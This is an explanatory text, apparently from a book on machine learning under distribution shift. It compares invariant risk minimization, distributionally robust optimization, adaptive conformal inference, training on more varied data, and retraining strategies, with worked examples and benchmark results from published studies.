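When the i.i.d. assumption fails, a developer still needs some assumption that connects the old data with the new cases. Researchers have proposed several weaker ones, but each has a drawback, such as lower accuracy on familiar cases, vaguer answers or the need for a steady supply of new labels.

### A relation that holds in every domain

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) explains that such a network can still make no mistakes on its training data by applying the background rule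 to most of the pictures and memorising the few that contradict it.

Suppose the pictures come from two countries, with 80% of the cows standing on grass in the first and 90% in the second. This difference is a sign that the background is unreliable, but pooling the two collections hides it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps them separate and searches for features of the input for which the same prediction rule is best in every domain. An animal's shape can meet this condition, but grass doesn't, because it is stronger evidence of a cow in the second country than in the first.

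Write R*ₑ* for the average loss in domain *e*, Φ for the function that extracts the features and *w* for the rule that uses them. IRM then solves this problem:

minimise Σ R*ₑ*(*w* applied to Φ), provided that *w* is the best rule for Φ in every training domain

This is too hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σ [ R*ₑ*(Φ) + λ × (slope of R*ₑ*(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

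In this practical version, Φ produces the prediction itself, and *w* scales all predictions to make them more or less confident. If changing *w* slightly would reduce the loss in some domain, the slope there is not zero and the penalty applies. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy.

IRM thus replaces the i.i.d. assumption with two others. Some useful relation between inputs and outcomes must be the same in all domains, including the new one, and the misleading relations must vary among the training domains. Zhao warns that a misleading feature can look stable if the training domains do not differ in the right ways. If 90% of cows stood on grass in both countries, nothing in the training data would lead IRM to reject grass as a feature.

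Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, but they reversed a quarter of the labels so that a digit's shape correctly predicted its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
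|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came within about six points of a model without access to colour, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. The trade-off was a loss of nearly 17 points on the familiar domains.

### When IRM fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a model of the data in which some features have a fixed relation to the outcome and others have one that varies by domain. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right rule when there are more training domains than features with a varying relation. With fewer domains, its solution relies on those features. Photographs may differ in hundreds of ways, such as background, lighting and camera, so a developer might need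 hundreds of domains.

When the inputs are not a linear mixture, a rule can provably satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and match the ideal rule on the training domains, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on domains far from the training ones. If the misleading relations reverse in those distant domains, almost all of the rule's answers are wrong.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem with the practical version that even infinitely many domains do not solve. They reduced the digit task to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape was wrong 10% of the time everywhere. Colour was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. The average losses in the test domain were:

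| Method | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical version of IRM | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The practical version fails because it tests only one adjustment, which raises or lowers the rule's confidence across all cases at once. In both training domains, its rule is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and too hesitant when they disagree. These errors cancel, so the adjustment would not help and the penalty is zero, although the rule still uses colour. In this example, all three trained rules give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence, so the damage would matter only to someone who needs probabilities.

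### Fair comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, where the test domain is new to the model, and had tested them with different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, compared nine methods under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, holding out each domain in turn for testing. Ordinary training pools all the training domains and minimises the average loss.

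| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Labelled cases from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four of the collections. They suspected it did well because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. They did not claim to have refuted earlier work, since other methods might benefit from the same improvements.

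On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended on how settings were chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using held-out cases from the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Colour is helpful in those domains, so choosing by accuracy there favours models that use it. When they used labelled cases from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%, but a developer facing this problem does not have those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes a method also say how to choose its settings.

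Tests on more realistic data gave similar results. In 2021 the Stanford AI Lab described WILDS, a benchmark of ten data sets with natural shifts between hospitals, cameras, countries and other sources. Existing methods for robust training did not consistently outperform ordinary training on it.

Later methods did raise scores on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, and *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits the best results to SWAD (2021) and MIRO (2022). SWAD looks for network weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of a pretrained model. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, a 2025 survey of methods for labelling every pixel in an image, describes the same change of approach, from trying to extract general features from the training domains to mostly trying to preserve what a large pretrained model already contains.

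Higher scores with pretrained models are hard to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the formal definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, so pretraining may already have covered a "new" domain. Son and colleagues found that the domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated and probably too easy for large models.

The 2020 result has largely held up for data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks and found that specialised methods generally gained little over ordinary training. The best method raised accuracy on sentiment analysis from 65.6% to 66.6%. Diagnosing faults in electric motors was an exception, where accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.2%. But the rankings changed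 from task to task, and one of the best methods for recognising kitchen activities was the worst on motors.

IRM still works when the misleading feature's link to the outcome differs between training domains. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built nine text classification settings from book reviews, news articles and film plots. Depending on the setting, the link arose because the outcome produced the feature, because the two shared a hidden cause, or because the selection of texts was biased. The link was always stronger in one training domain than in the other, and it was reversed in the test. On the test data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data.

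These settings suit the method because the researchers made the misleading relation vary and kept the useful one constant. They also trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model. They cite an earlier study in which IRM helped little when the domains were natural genres of text, but more when researchers had built the domains to differ in a known bias. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) add in *Moment Alignment* that, in practice, there is generally no single rule that is best in every domain unless someone has trained the features to allow one. IRM is therefore most promising for a developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut and can collect domains in which the shortcut's strength differs.

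### A limit on how far the data can shift

Distributionally robust optimization does not look for a stable relation. The developer specifies a set *U* of distributions that deployment might have, and chooses the model *h* whose worst error over that set is lowest:

minimise over *h* the maximum, over all Q in *U*, of the error of *h* under Q

Importance weighting needs the actual mix of deployment inputs, while this method needs only limits on it. Suppose a hospital can choose between two models. Model A misjudges 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones, and model B misjudges 10% and 12%. Old patients make up 20% of the training data, and the hospital wants to allow for a larger share in future:

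| Largest share of old patients allowed for | Worst error of A | Worst error of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 10.4% | A |
| 30% | 9.5% | 10.6% | A |
| 60% | 14.0% | 11.2% | B |
| 100% | 20.0% | 12.0% | B |

Model B makes fewer mistakes than A only if more than about 38% of the patients are old. A hospital that allows for any share up to 100% chooses B, and if the share then stays at 20%, B makes 24 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than A would have. Setting the limit too wide can therefore lead to a worse choice of model. In the extreme case, the set allows any link between inputs and outcomes. A model that makes definite predictions could then be wrong every time, so the method would select a coin toss, which is wrong only half the time whatever the link is.

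The best-known version, group DRO, minimises the error in the worst group. The error on any mixture of the groups is an average of their errors, so it can't exceed that of the worst one. Group DRO therefore protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but not against a new group. With the coloured digits, colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both, so colour beats shape in every mixture of the two domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of training amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the domains, which is why it would not produce a model that relies on shape, the safer feature.

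Group DRO also requires a group label for every training case, and small groups make the worst error hard to measure. With 50 cases, Hoeffding's margin is about 19 percentage points either way, so a group may look worst by chance. If a group's outcomes are largely random, the method may sacrifice accuracy on everyone else for little gain. For example, it may do so to reduce the error on patients with incomplete records from 31% to 30%, when 30% is the lowest error any model can achieve. Developers can subtract a baseline from each group's error to reflect how hard the group is to predict, but they then have to estimate the baselines.

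In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, group DRO had an average accuracy of 65.5%, against 67.0% for ordinary training. The gap was largest on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%. Group DRO protects against changes in the mixture of training styles, but the test style was always outside those mixtures. Giving more weight to the hardest training styles may also have left less weight for those that resembled the test style.

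The results are much better when the limit suits the problem. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a method that also uses a small number of unlabelled inputs from the new domain. The method outperformed ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where the background misleadingly suggests the type of bird, and by 49.5 points on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. On coloured digits the gain was 6.6 points. Researchers use all three collections because they contain strong misleading relations, so the gains are probably not typical.

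### No assumption about the distribution

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data arise. Like other conformal methods, it gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, and the developer chooses how often the set may leave out the true outcome, for example 10% of the time.

An ordinary conformal method uses past errors to decide how large the sets must be, which works if the cases are exchangeable. The adaptive version adjusts a working error level α*ₜ* after every case:

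α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ × (target − miss*ₜ*)

Here miss*ₜ* is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss changes the level by 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.009, which makes the next sets wider. A hit raises the level by 0.001, which makes them slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level can stay steady only if the system misses one case in ten.

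The guarantee follows from arithmetic. If the level falls to zero or below, the system lists every possible outcome and cannot miss, so the level never drops below −0.009. If the level starts at 0.1 and there are *m* misses in 1,000 cases, it ends at 0.1 + 0.001 × (1,000 − *m*) − 0.009 × *m*. This can't be less than −0.009, so *m* is at most 110, even if an opponent chooses the data to cause as many misses as possible. By the same reasoning, the miss rate over 10,000 cases must be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%.

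However, the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, not to any particular case or group. If 900 patients are young and 100 are old, a system that is right about every young patient and wrong about every old one has exactly the promised 10% miss rate. A system could even meet the target by listing every possible outcome for 90% of patients and none for the rest.

The method also needs the true outcome of each case soon afterwards. A system that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand learns the outcome within a day, while a lender with two-year loans would be adjusting to customers from two years ago. A larger step size makes the method adapt faster after a change, but also makes the sets fluctuate more when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. Its hit rate stayed close to the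 target throughout, while the hit rate of a method with a fixed level drifted away.

### More varied training data

A developer can also train on more kinds of data so that fewer deployment cases are unfamiliar. This replaces the assumption of one distribution with the assumption that the new domain has enough in common with the training domains. The study of the LAION image collection found that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depended heavily on having drawings in its training data, but it did not separate the effects of different styles.

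Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, did so by training CLIP on mixtures that they controlled. They started with natural images and added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches or "quickdraw" doodles, keeping the total size comparable. They divided the object classes into two groups and always tested on the second. The results for sketches were:

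| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and sketches of the other classes | 19.2% |
| Natural images and all styles except sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of the other classes only | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of the test classes too | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, although CLIP had been given no sketch data. But the best of these mixtures still gave accuracy about 14 points below that of a model trained on sketches of the right objects. Some styles helped more than others, and some slightly lowered accuracy on the test style.

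Adding sketches of only some classes slightly lowered the score. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, so the shortcut would cause errors. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy in the mixture with all styles rose from 28.1% to 36.9%.

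Training on varied styles hardly helped with the doodles. A model trained on all styles recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the other classes. Removing style names from the captions did not fix this. Inside the network, doodles activated different neurons from other images of the same objects, so what the model had learned about a dog in a painting was of little use for a doodle of a dog. The general findings held across three base collections of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, though these are much smaller than those used to train commercial models.

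In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves that if one-way functions exist, training data with the same distribution as the deployment data is not always best for algorithms that have to run in a reasonable time. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on their existence, which nobody has proved.

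In one construction, a secret key determines the correct label of every input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and for nearly all of them, no fast algorithm can tell the labels from coin flips without the key. But the labels of 100 special inputs give the key directly. If deployment cases are drawn uniformly from all inputs, training cases from the same distribution will almost never include a special one. A learner trained only on the special inputs can read off the key and use it to label every other input.

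An algorithm with unlimited time could also learn from ordinary cases, so the result is about computation, not missing information. Pérez-Guijarro calls for more natural examples, but the proof gives a reason to include unusually informative cases in training, even if they are rare in deployment. A test set should still match deployment, because it is used to estimate the error there.

### Retraining and local data

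Developers can also accept that the distribution changes and keep replacing the model. They then assume only that the next cases will resemble recent ones long enough for each model to be useful.

The simplest policy is to retrain on a schedule. Suppose each retraining costs *C*, and each month of age adds *g* to the monthly cost of a model's errors. If outcomes arrive after a delay of *L* months and the developer retrains every *T* months, the average monthly cost is

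*C*/*T* + *g* × (*L* + *T*/2)

The cheapest retraining interval is √(2*C*/*g*). If retraining costs $20,000 and the monthly cost of errors rises by $1,000 each month, that is about 6.3 months. Retraining and ageing between updates cost a total of about $6,300 a month. For a lender that waits 24 months for outcomes, the delay adds another $24,000 a month, which no retraining schedule can reduce. The formula assumes that models age steadily, but real models can keep their accuracy for years or lose it suddenly. Nykredit's models lost only about 0.01 of AUROC between the two periods, so frequent retraining could have restored little ranking ability.

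Retraining on an alarm avoids unnecessary updates and can respond sooner to a sudden change, but the alarm has to suit the data. The forecasting system in which a test martingale raised the alarm in all 135 runs became less accurate because it kept responding to the alarms. Even when an alarm is correct, there are few cases from after the change to train on. By the earlier formula for choosing the best of 1,000 rules, the expected loss from limited data is at most 0.6 percentage points with 100,000 cases and at most 10.7 points with 300. If the change has made the old model only five points worse, a new model trained on 300 cases could do worse than the old one.

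Retraining also can't make harder cases easier or correct a weak method. It would have recovered less than half of the accuracy lost on the yearbook photographs and removed less than half of Google Flu Trends' overestimate in its worst week.

When a model moves to a new place, the equivalent of retraining is to collect local data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a small set of cartoons. Dong and colleagues measured how much data from the new domain could help by training a model on it directly:

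| New domain | Ordinary training elsewhere | Best specialised method | Training on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, average of four operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Motor faults, hardest condition | 42.3% | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| Actions of cartoon characters | 53.4% | 55.8% | 88.5% |
| Activities in a first kitchen | 57.5% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Activities in a third kitchen | 60.7% | 66.6% | 76.8% |

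For motors and cartoons, local data helped far more than any specialised method. In the first kitchen, local data improved the result of ordinary training by less than three points, so most of the remaining errors there had some cause other than the change of kitchen. The last column does not show the minimum number of local examples needed. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, the number needed to close the gap tended to grow in proportion to the size of the gap.

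Local data can do harm if they cover only part of the new domain, as the sketches of some classes did. A lender that retrains early on its newest loans has the same problem, because defaults are overrepresented among the loans with known outcomes. Similarly, if a failed table join has filled a column with zeros, a retrained model learns to ignore that column and may do badly once engineers repair it. In a hospital where doctors act on the predictions, retraining on the resulting records can lead the new model to rate high-risk patients as safe.

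Developers can guard against some of this by keeping the old model and running both on recent cases that neither has trained on. Suppose that exactly one model is right in 100 of 1,000 such cases, and that the new model is right in 60 of those 100. If the models were equally good, the new one would be right in 60 or more only about 3% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the recent cases are complete, so the lender would have to use loans old enough to have defaulted or been repaid.
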